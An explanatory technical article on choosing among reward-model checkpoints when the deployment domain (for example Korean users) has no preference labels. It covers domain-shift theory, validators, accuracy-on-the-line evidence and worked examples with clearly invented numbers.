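# How to choose and trust a reward model when the deployment domain has no labels

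## What choosing a reward model without target labels involves

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its scores in place of new ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. A simpler use is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, errors in the scores affect the answers users read. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats the reward model as an imperfect proxy for what people want, and notes that optimizing too hard against it can make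 the answers worse.

Human judgements are plentiful for some kinds of data and scarce for others. Suppose a team is about to launch an assistant in Korean, but has thousands of human comparisons of English answers and none of Korean ones. It has trained reward models using three different recipes, in ten training runs in total, and saved four checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training) from each run. The team has to choose one of these 40 checkpoints to put into production.

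The case resembles published research. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 86,000 English comparisons and tested them in Korean and three other languages. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also covers transfer from English to Korean, using comparisons from online forums.

The main reason not to simply collect Korean labels is that good ones take a lot of labour. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker Nvidia built an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons. For each comparison, three to five annotators read a prompt and two responses, marked on a six-step scale which response was better and by how much, and wrote a short justification. Nvidia kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped the comparison if even those lay more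 than two points apart. Over 6,400 annotators took part. Korean accounts for 10.4% of the 8,063 multilingual comparisons, or roughly 840. Their prompts were sent to ChatGPT before April 2023 and may look little like what the invented team's customers will ask. Most earlier open datasets of this kind contain only English. Unlabelled text may be easy to obtain even in languages where preference labels are expensive, as *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) points out. The team has plenty of Korean prompts from a pilot and can generate as many responses to them as it likes.

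### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which one the annotator preferred. To get from pairs to scores, a developer needs some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden positive strength, and sets the probability that a judge prefers a to b at a's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

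P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 1.5 points gives about 0.82.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual way to train such a model. The developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts the whole to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the quantity to minimize is

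loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.20 if the preferred response leads by 1.5 points and about 1.70 if it trails by 1.5. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

The loss is hard to interpret, so people usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gets 50%. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while the loss also depends on the difference between the scores. Doubling every score changes the loss but not the accuracy, so the two measures can disagree about which checkpoint is best.

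Neither measure depends on the absolute level of the scores. Suppose a checkpoint gives two answers to a Korean question 2.0 and 0.5. Add 10 to both and they become 12.0 and 10.5. The lead is still 1.5 points, and the ranking, the probability and the loss are all unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the general version, in which the added amount can be any function f of the prompt x:

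r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x).

Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies each strength e^r by the same factor e^f(x), which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the probability. The proof covers pairs and rankings of any number of responses.

A reward model's scores have no natural zero, and their baseline can differ from one prompt to the next, so only differences between responses to the same prompt carry information about preference. If one checkpoint's scores on Korean answers average 7 and another's average −2, those averages are not evidence that the first is better.

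### What there is to choose

The team's 40 checkpoints differ in base model, recipe and hyperparameters all at once. The base model is the language model that training starts from, and Hong and colleagues used two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The recipe is the data and the loss. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. For *RLBFF* (2025), the developers tried three learning rates for each of their scalar reward models, which output a single number. The *Compass-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes four reward models that differed in learning rate, in the schedule for lowering it, and in whether training went through the data once or twice. Its developers then averaged the weights of the four instead of picking one.

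The last choice is when to stop training. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found its reward model fairly insensitive to the learning rate but quite sensitive to the number of epochs, or passes through the data. After several epochs the model had overfitted, matching its training pairs too closely and doing worse on others. A single epoch has since become the common practice, but developers still have to choose the base model and training recipe, and decide whether an earlier checkpoint would serve Korean users better than the final one.

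If the launch were in English, choosing a reward model would be almost mechanical. The team would set aside, say, 2,000 English pairs before training, then choose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) describes the same routine for image classifiers, in which developers periodically check the model on labelled held-out data, keep the best checkpoint from each run, then keep the best of those. Reward models have long been chosen this way too. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI's researchers often trained several copies from different random starting points and chose between them by held-out loss or accuracy.

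The method works because the held-out pairs are a random sample of the same kind of data the model will score later. For any one checkpoint, accuracy on the sample is an unbiased estimate of future accuracy. With 2,000 pairs and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error of that estimate is about one percentage point. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy out of 40 will look slightly better than it is, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be partly luck. Measuring that checkpoint again on a second batch of fresh pairs corrects for this.

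That reasoning doesn't apply to Korean. More English pairs would shrink the standard error towards zero, but only for the estimate of accuracy in English. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. A held-out test from the original data measures whether the model learned that dataset's preferences, while a test from elsewhere measures whether what it learned is still useful when prompts or response styles change.

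### Two ways for the data to change

Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, define a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label indicates which response the annotator preferred. The source domain is the one with labels, which is English in the running example. The target domain is the one the model encounters in deployment, where there are no labels. Domains can also differ in ways other than language. Le and colleagues treat three helpfulness datasets as three domains because their prompts, response styles and annotation rules may all differ.

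The distribution has two parts, either of which can change: p(x), how often each input x occurs, and p(y | x), how likely each label y is given x.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. Korean customers, for example, ask about Korean tax forms in Korean but still prefer the answer that gets the form right. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports a closely related experiment, in which reward models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with judgements from the same annotators. It also reports tests that changed the responses instead of the prompts, using new responses generated by other language models. The team can expect this second change too, because its Korean assistant will not write like the models that produced its English pairs.

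Concept shift is a change in the rule that determines which answer is better. Suppose the English annotators preferred a chatty answer with a friendly opening to a brief formal one, but the Korean customers, given the same two answers in translation, would prefer the formal one. The correct label has flipped although only the pair's language has changed. Different annotation guidelines can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues told their code annotators to consider comments and coding style along with correctness, while two popular reward-model benchmarks use only correctness to label answers to coding questions. The first rule could favor a well-commented program with a bug over a working program without comments, and the second would favor the working one.

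The amount of concept shift between English and Korean users has to be measured. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study of 15,000 people in five countries, found that people's preferences vary far more than the responses of 21 leading language models do. This is a reason to take concept shift seriously, but variation among people doesn't establish a difference between users of two languages. The Korean tests described earlier can't settle the question either. In both cases, the researchers machine-translated English data and kept the original labels, so the language changed but the preferences behind the labels did not.

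The distinction matters because unlabelled Korean prompts can show that the inputs have changed, but if only the rule has changed, adaptation is impossible without labelled target data, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) states.

In practice the two are also hard to tell apart. Some real preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, no set of scores can reproduce that. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences don't fit, the best Bradley–Terry reward model depends on which responses were sampled for the comparisons. So a new mix of responses can change which scores are best even if every person would judge every pair as before.

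### Names for the training recipes

The team's first recipe is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools all the labelled data and minimizes the average loss. For a reward model, this means minimizing the average Bradley–Terry loss over the English pairs from all the datasets. The result is a source-only model, trained on source labels with no adaptation to the target domain.

The second recipe is a form of domain generalization, which means training on several labelled domains to do well on an unseen one, with no target data. The team might treat its English pairs on coding, health and small talk as separate domains and train the model to rely on patterns that hold across all three, hoping they also hold in Korean. The third recipe, unsupervised domain adaptation, trains on labelled source data together with unlabelled target data. Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices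 for Domain Adaptation*, write its objective as the sum of an ordinary loss on the labelled source data and an adaptation loss that needs no target labels. Researchers have built reward models this way.

Most of this vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers. The definitions also apply to reward models, but the numerical findings may not, because a classifier chooses among fixed categories while a reward model produces a score with no fixed reference point.

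### Validators, oracles and the selection gap

A validator is a rule for selecting a model by scoring the candidates without target labels. The team scores all 40 checkpoints with the validator and deploys the one that scores highest. The simplest validator is held-out English accuracy, which, as Musgrave and colleagues explain, assumes the two domains are similar enough that high source accuracy implies high target accuracy. Other validators use the unlabelled Korean data, for instance by checking how confident a model is on it.

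Researchers who study validators have target labels but hide them until the end. They can then use oracle selection, which picks the model by its accuracy on those labels. A real deployment could not do this, and the result serves as a ceiling that depends on the study's rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which studies image classifiers, limits its oracle to 20 hyperparameter settings per algorithm and the final checkpoint of each run. It warns that an oracle with such limits can be pessimistic as well as optimistic.

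The selection gap is the oracle-selected model's target accuracy minus that of the validator-selected model. Suppose an outsider had secretly labelled 1,000 Korean pairs. The table shows invented numbers for four of the team's 40 checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | English accuracy | Korean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, end of the epoch | 78.4% | 66.0% |
| ERM, halfway through | 77.1% | 69.2% |
| Domain generalization, end of the epoch | 76.9% | 70.5% |
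| Unsupervised adaptation, end of the epoch | 74.8% | 61.3% |

Suppose the first row has the highest English accuracy of all 40, and the third has the highest Korean accuracy. Selecting by English accuracy then gives a Korean accuracy of 66.0%, while the oracle gives 70.5%, so the selection gap is 4.5 percentage points. A validator that chose the second row would have a gap of 1.3 points.

If the 40 checkpoints average 64.0% in Korean, a random pick has an expected gap of 6.5 points, so selecting by English accuracy recovered 2.0 of those 6.5 points. With 1,000 pairs, each Korean accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the second validator's gap of 1.3 points could easily be noise. A small gap does not mean that the chosen model is good. Even the oracle's pick scores the wrong response higher in about three out of ten Korean pairs, and a validator can only choose from the checkpoints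 that the team has trained.

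## What unlabelled data can and cannot show about a reward model

Even without labels, the team can measure a great deal about its Korean data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, split the process that produces a preference dataset into three factors:

P(prompt) × P(two responses | prompt) × P(label | prompt, two responses).

With enough unlabelled data, the team can learn the first two factors as precisely as it likes. Pairwise accuracy also depends on the third.

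### Two populations that look the same

Two hypothetical populations of Korean users send the same prompts and receive the same pairs of answers, one longer than the other. In any given pair, 70% of users in population A prefer the longer answer, while 70% in population B prefer the shorter one. The team has to choose between a reward model that always scores the longer answer higher and one that always scores the shorter answer higher.

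| | Accuracy in population A | Accuracy in population B |
|---|---|---|
| Long-answer model | 70% | 30% |
| Short-answer model | 30% | 70% |

Everything the team can compute without Korean labels is the same in both cases, including the English accuracies, the Korean text and the two models' scores. So any selection rule picks the long-answer model with the same probability q in both. A wrong pick costs 40 points of accuracy, which makes the expected selection gap

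40 × (1 − q) points in population A, and 40 × q points in population B.

The two gaps add up to 40, so at least one is 20 or more. Choosing by coin toss gives a gap of exactly 20 in each population, and no rule has a better worst case. A deterministic rule has a gap of 0 in one population and 40 in the other. Collecting more Korean prompts doesn't help, because the argument holds even with an unlimited supply.

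Using the English labels to choose a reward model assumes that Korean users have similar tastes to the English annotators. If the annotators prefer longer answers, the long-answer model is the sensible choice under that assumption, but choosing it loses the full 40 points if the Korean users are population B.

The 70% figure is realistic. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people picked the higher-quality of two outputs in 66.9% of comparisons, and the higher-quality output was the longer one in 99.3% of all comparisons. Preferences also reverse between real groups. Movva and colleagues measured how refusals affect preferences, holding length constant. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. The prompts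 in the two datasets also differ, so this doesn't show two groups disagreeing about the same pairs.

### A bound with a term that needs target labels

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the classic bound on target error for classifiers with two possible outputs. A reward model judging a preference pair is such a classifier, since it picks one response or the other, and its error is one minus its pairwise accuracy. For every model h in a class of models H,

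ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ,

plus a sampling term that shrinks as the unlabelled data grows. Here ε_T(h) is the target error and ε_S(h) is the source error, which the team can estimate from held-out English pairs.

The divergence d compares how often models disagree in the two domains. Any two models in H pick different responses at some rate on English pairs and at some rate on Korean pairs. The largest difference between those rates, over all choices of two models, is ½d. Measuring d takes no labels, and Ben-David and colleagues approximate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Telling English from Korean is trivially easy. A class of large neural networks probably contains two models that agree on all English pairs and disagree on all Korean ones. If so, ½d is 1 and the bound allows any target error.

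The last term, λ, is the lowest combined source and target error that any single model in H achieves. If it is large, no model in H does well in both domains, and source labels are a poor guide to the target.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two models disagree on target data. That rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on source data. Their disagreement rate on source data is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

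Suppose English annotators prefer the longer answer 70% of the time, and H contains only the long-answer and short-answer models. The two models disagree on every pair in both languages, so d is 0. The long-answer model's source error is 0.3. In population A, λ is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. In population B, the source and target errors sum to 1.0 for either model, so λ is 1.0. The measurable terms are the same in both populations. Since λ includes a target error, the team can't estimate it without target labels or an assumption that takes their place.

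The example also shows how loose the bound is for preferences. In population A the long-answer model's target error is 0.3, but the bound only guarantees at most 0.9, because disagreement among people contributes 0.3 to each half of λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves a version that replaces λ with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. That difference is 0 in population A and 0.4 in population B, which gives bounds of 0.3 and 0.7, equal to the true errors. Like λ, this difference depends on target labels, unless the team assumes covariate shift, which makes it zero. A similar bound for reward models uses the Wasserstein distance to measure divergence.

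### How aligning the domains can backfire

If the domains look too different, one remedy is to train a model whose internal features look alike in both. Zhao and colleagues give a small example where this remedy fails completely. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0.

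Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, so no test on the inputs can tell them apart. But the label is 1 above ½ for source inputs and below ½ for target inputs. At every point a classifier is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and lowering the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

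Something similar could happen to a reward model. Suppose people in both languages prefer answers of about 250 words. English answers run from 100 to 200 words, so people prefer the longer one, while Korean answers run from 300 to 400, so they prefer the shorter one. A model that favors whichever answer is closer to 250 words gets every pair right. Now suppose adaptation aligns the languages by measuring each answer's length against the average in its own language. The model learns from English that longer is better and gets every Korean pair wrong. A model trained on English alone might have made the same mistake without the alignment, but a model that was right in both languages was still possible. The alignment removed that possibility by turning a covariate shift into a concept shift, even though people's preferences stayed the same.

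Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in digit classifiers. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. A validator that scores checkpoints on source accuracy and feature alignment would tend to favor the later, worse ones.

They also proved that when label frequencies differ between domains, aligning the features puts a lower bound on the sum of the two errors. If the order of the responses is random, each position wins half the time in every domain, so the bound is zero. The errors can still be large, as they are in the counterexample, where the label frequencies are also equal.

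### The 2026 result on prediction sets

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proved a related limit for classifiers. A prediction set is a list of plausible labels that a classifier returns instead of a single guess. Class-conditional coverage means that, for each class, the list includes that class in at least, say, 90% of the cases that belong to it. Listing every label always achieves this, so the difficulty is keeping the lists short.

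Their Proposition 2 compares two target populations with identical inputs. Suppose a classifier reads medical scans, 20% of which look unusual. In the first population, a disease appears in 5% of all scans, all of them ordinary-looking. The second population has those same cases, but every unusual scan shows the disease too, so unusual scans make up 80% of the cases. To cover 90% of cases in the second population, a rule has to list the disease on at least 87.5% of the unusual scans. Because the inputs are identical, the rule lists the disease just as often in the first population, where no unusual scan shows it. The lists there are at least 0.175 labels longer on average than necessary (87.5% of 20%). Unlimited unlabelled data doesn't help, as with the two populations of Korean users.

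Han and colleagues also tested real shifts, using image and action-recognition classifiers. They compared separate thresholds for each class, set from source labels, with one shared threshold. Separate thresholds raised coverage for the weakest classes in several cases. When the target was another action-recognition dataset, recorded with a different sensor, coverage of the worst class stayed near zero. In the shift from sketches to realistic images, average coverage of the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, while the lists grew from 4.9 labels to 13.9. The source thresholds alone were not enough to predict which outcome to expect.

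Target labels solve the problem, but it can take many of them. Estimating the thresholds for K classes to within a tolerance ε requires a number of labels proportional to K log K / ε². Han and colleagues prove that no procedure with a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, their procedure needed 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, before it could set a finite threshold for every class. Choosing a reward model doesn't require a threshold for each class, so the K log K factor doesn't apply, but the 1/ε² factor still does because halving the standard error of a pairwise accuracy takes four times as many labelled pairs.

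### Which assumptions make selection possible

Proposition 2 allows any relation between target inputs and target labels. Han and colleagues point out that guarantees can become possible again under an assumption that links the two domains, such as covariate shift, label shift or a bounded density ratio.

Under covariate shift, English labels show how often a checkpoint is right on each kind of pair, and unlabelled Korean data shows how common each kind is. Suppose a checkpoint is right on 75% of pairs with answers of similar length and on 55% of pairs with a large gap. If 40% of the Korean pairs are the first kind and 60% are the second, its Korean accuracy is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 55% = 63%. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, in which target error is a loss estimated from source data and averaged over target inputs. Importance weighting, which counts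 source pairs more heavily if they resemble target pairs, also assumes covariate shift.

In the Chinese preference data of *Cheems* (2025), annotators tended to favor the longer answer when the length gap was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. A new mix of pairs could therefore reverse the average preference between longer and shorter answers, even if annotators' judgments of any given pair stayed the same. A team that assumed covariate shift could correct for this.

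In addition to covariate shift, every kind of target pair has to occur in the source data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which adaptation is impossible without this overlap or some other assumption. Korean text never occurs in English data, so the overlap requirement fails if taken literally. The team has to assume that translation, or the base model's multilingual features, places pairs from both languages in the same categories. The 250-word example shows how this assumption can fail.

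Under label shift, label frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) applies this assumption within groups of people. It combines a classifier's error rates on source data with label frequencies estimated from unlabelled target data to calculate the classifier's error on the target data.

Label shift is much less useful for preference pairs. If the responses are in random order, each label always occurs half the time, so assuming label shift means assuming that nothing changes. The team could instead list the longer answer first, so that the label records whether it won. Populations A and B then differ by exactly a label shift, with the longer answer winning 70% of the time in A and 30% in B. The team still can't tell them apart, because the pairs in which the longer answer wins look just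 like the pairs in which it loses.

A bounded density ratio means that no combination of prompt, responses and label is more than M times as common in the target domain as in the source. A model's target error is then at most M times its source error. If 30% of English judgements favor the shorter answer and M is 1.2, at most 36% of Korean judgements can favor it. This rules out population B, since M would have to be about 2.3 to allow it. Unlabelled data can help check the ratio for inputs but not for labels, so the value of M is partly a guess.

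Labels from many other populations can also help show what users in an unlabelled domain prefer. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) treat each annotator or reviewer as a domain and give the classifier information about that domain, which can be as little as a sample of unlabelled text. They prove that the best classifier with this information is never worse than the best one without it, and is better when the right answer depends on the domain. For example, if people who write formally also prefer formal answers in dozens of labelled populations, then Korean prompts are evidence of what Korean users prefer, but only if Korean users follow the same pattern.

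*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Correcting for the wrong type can be less accurate than making no correction. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which music-streaming subscribers will leave. They estimated its F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1. When users had really become less active, importance weighting was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that the score had not changed. When a database fault had set half the users' recorded activity to zero, importance weighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change.

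### How plausible the assumptions are for preferences

Zhu and colleagues note that in the usual image benchmarks a single classifier does well in every domain, since a dog is labelled a dog in both a photograph and a painting. In language tasks, different people often read the same sentence differently, so the best classifier can change with the population. Success on image benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about reward models whose target users may want something different.

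Covariate shift is most plausible when the target domain consists of the same questions in translation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested something close to this and, unlike the machine-translated Korean tests, collected new judgements. Professionals translated 60 prompts and their responses into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and people in five countries, not including Korea, chose the responses they liked. Preferences clustered roughly around a balance between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression, with substantial minorities on every side. This mildly supports covariate shift for average preferences on those two dimensions.

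Choosing a reward model for a new culture is harder. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test covering ten cultures, including Korea's, in which a reward model has to pick the one appropriate answer out of four. They also used 17 reward models to train language models. The reward models' accuracy on a translated general benchmark explained less than a tenth of the variation in the language models' performance on cultural tasks, while their accuracy on the new test explained more than 60%.

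Among the ten reward models with the highest averages in their published scores, the best in English scores 77.5% in English and 73.3% in Korean. The best in Korean scores 77.5% in Korean, so selecting by English score loses 4.2 points. A random pick from the ten would do slightly better in Korean, averaging 74.6%. A list of overall leaders exaggerates such trade-offs, because a model that is weak in one language has to be strong in others to make the list. The wrong answers also came from language models prompted with mismatched cultural references, so a low score may reflect ignorance of Korea more than a difference in taste. Either way, culture-specific labels seem to help. In *CRISP* (2026), small reward models trained on such labels chose better answers to culturally sensitive questions than much larger general models did.

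What counts as a better response may change in a new profession. In the clinical cases in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), people tended to prefer longer responses, and the responses they preferred tended to be worse on safety-critical criteria. A hospital that wants safe answers would face concept shift if it used a reward model trained on such preferences, even if the questions stayed the same. The study didn't compare clinicians with lay people, so it doesn't show whether their preferences differ.

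The first problem with harder tasks is too little overlap with the labelled data. A correct proof is still better than a wrong one, but labelled data with few hard problems can't show how often a reward model is right on them. In the same clinical study, failures of accuracy and harmlessness rose sharply on longer case descriptions, and the conflict between preference and safety appeared in both short and long cases. The labelling rule may also change, because annotators who can spot a mistake in an easy answer may miss one in a hard answer and choose the more fluent response.

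## Selecting with labels from other domains

Several validators use the team's thousands of English labels. Some take a checkpoint's English accuracy unchanged, and others adjust it using unlabelled Korean data.

An invented example shows how much the adjustment can matter. Suppose 90% of the English prompts and 30% of the Korean prompts are short, and the rest are long. Two of the 40 checkpoints, A and B, have the following pairwise accuracies in both languages.

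| | Share of English pairs | Share of Korean pairs | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 90% | 30% | 80% | 74% |
| Long prompts | 10% | 70% | 55% | 66% |

A is ahead in English, with 77.5% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 55%) against 73.2% for B, but B is ahead in Korean, with 68.4% against 62.5%.

### Held-out source accuracy

For each checkpoint, this validator's output is pairwise accuracy on N held-out English pairs:

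source accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[r(preferred) > r(rejected)],

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Here A has the higher value, and choosing it leaves a selection gap of 5.9 points, however many English pairs the team collects.

The same problem can arise without a change of language. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that in reinforcement learning, a reward model scores only outputs from the language model being trained, so its accuracy on pairs from other sources may be misleading.

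Source accuracy can still help decide when to stop training. Le and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, using labels from a smaller reward model, and tested them on two other helpfulness datasets. Stopping early using held-out HelpSteer3 pairs raised accuracy by 2.3 points on Anthropic's data and 1.5 points on UltraFeedback.

### Accuracy on the line

The main argument for selecting by source accuracy is empirical. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and plotted each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy. They put both axes on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On many shifts, the points fell close to a rising straight line. Target accuracy was often well below source accuracy, but the models stayed in roughly the same order, which is all we need to choose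 between them.

For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a new set collected in a similar way, the line explained 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997). For satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region, R² was 0.984. A team producing 40 checkpoints varies the hyperparameters, the length of training and the amount of training data, and changing any of these moved models along the line without shifting it.

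Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which such a line appears. Inputs from two classes form two round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centers by α and the spread of each cloud by γ, and moves the centers in a random direction. A linear classifier that doesn't depend on that direction falls near a line of slope α/γ, and the deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Pretraining data that contains information about the shift can break this pattern by putting some models above the line. In the Korean case, two base models trained on different amounts of Korean text might well lie on different lines.

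Something similar happened with wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Pretrained classifiers followed a different line from those trained from scratch. The relationship was also affected by the weight decay used in fine-tuning, a setting that keeps a model's weights small. On tissue images from a new hospital there was no clear line, and classifiers with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

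Even a very high R² may not mean that the line ranks the team's checkpoints correctly. The R² is calculated over models that range from poor to excellent, while the team's checkpoints may all lie within four points of each other, where small departures from the line can change their order. The team also can't check that its own line slopes upwards, because, as *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) notes, fitting the line takes labelled target data.

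### When the line slopes the wrong way

Later work found that higher source accuracy can go with lower target accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (*Accuracy on the wrong line*, 2024) trained more than 400 classifiers on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Source and target accuracy were negatively correlated among classifiers that had memorized every training label, including the wrong ones. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, or when early stopping, stronger regularization or a smaller network prevented memorization.

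Their explanation is that a model has to use irrelevant features to memorize a wrong label. This may barely reduce accuracy on source data, but it does harm when those features shift. In their linear simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy. Preference labels are noisy too, so reward models could have the same problem, though training for a single epoch should reduce memorization.

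Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that a positive correlation between source and target accuracy across a whole dataset can hide a negative one within part of it. They searched target datasets for subsets with a negative correlation, then checked the result on models they had not used in the search. For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full target set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. Such a subset contained about half the target examples in a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, but only 6% in a set of sketches. The search was designed to find negative correlations, but randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and selecting the hardest examples gave a correlation near zero. A reward model could therefore improve on average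 in Korean while getting worse for a large group of users.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading clues, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks show the line, which suggests that they don't contain such shifts. So how often the line appears in benchmarks is a poor guide to how often it will appear in deployment.

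### The evidence for reward models

The closest test on reward models is *M-RewardBench*, for which Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an English benchmark into 23 languages, including Korean, and scored about 25 reward models on it. The models' English scores correlated at 0.92 with their average scores across the other languages, and the two rankings correlated at 0.89.

That is good evidence for coarse choices when only the language changes. The translated pairs kept their English labels, which largely rules out concept shift. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with those labels 94% to 98% of the time on a sample that the researchers had already filtered and corrected. The reward models also differed far more than one team's checkpoints do, ranging from 3 to 104 billion parameters and covering several designs. Language models prompted to act as judges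 lost 3% on average outside English, while reward models with a trained scoring layer lost more than 8%. A team comparing the two designs by English score would therefore tend to overrate the models with a scoring layer.

Le and colleagues' results allow a small check of a broader shift, between helpfulness datasets, though they didn't fit a line. Of eight ways of training the same model on HelpSteer3, the one with the highest source accuracy was 1.8 points behind the best on Anthropic's data and 1.1 points behind the best on UltraFeedback. The method that did best on Anthropic's data was the worst on HelpSteer3 by a wide margin. When they trained on Anthropic's data instead, one method led another by 0.3 points on that data but trailed it by 2.5 on HelpSteer3. Choosing by source accuracy worked reasonably well in the first case but didn't help separate closely matched methods in the second.

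Nobody seems to have repeated Miller and colleagues' experiment with reward models, testing many checkpoints and hyperparameter settings from the same recipes against new judgements from target users.

### Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation

If the labelled data come from several domains, the team can rehearse the move to a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include this among their three selection rules. The inputs are K labelled domains and a list of hyperparameter settings. With English pairs on coding, health and small talk, the team trains three models for each setting, each on two of the domains, and tests each model on the domain it missed:

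score(setting) = (1/K) Σ accuracy on domain k of the model trained without domain k.

The team picks the setting with the highest score and uses it to train a final model on all three domains. Comparing ten settings would take 30 extra training runs, and the procedure doesn't score the final model.

Testing on a held-out source domain shows how well a setting copes with changes in the labelling rule, which ordinary source accuracy does not. If the health annotators valued caution and the coding annotators valued brevity, a setting that copes badly with such differences will score lower. The method fails when the differences among the source domains don't resemble the difference between source and target, as when all the source domains are in English and the target is in another language.

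Three domains also make a very small sample. Suppose one setting scores 72%, 66% and 69% on the missing domains and another scores 68%, 70% and 71%. The second averages 0.7 points higher, but the differences vary so much between domains that the standard error of that average difference is 2.4 points, even if each accuracy is measured without error.

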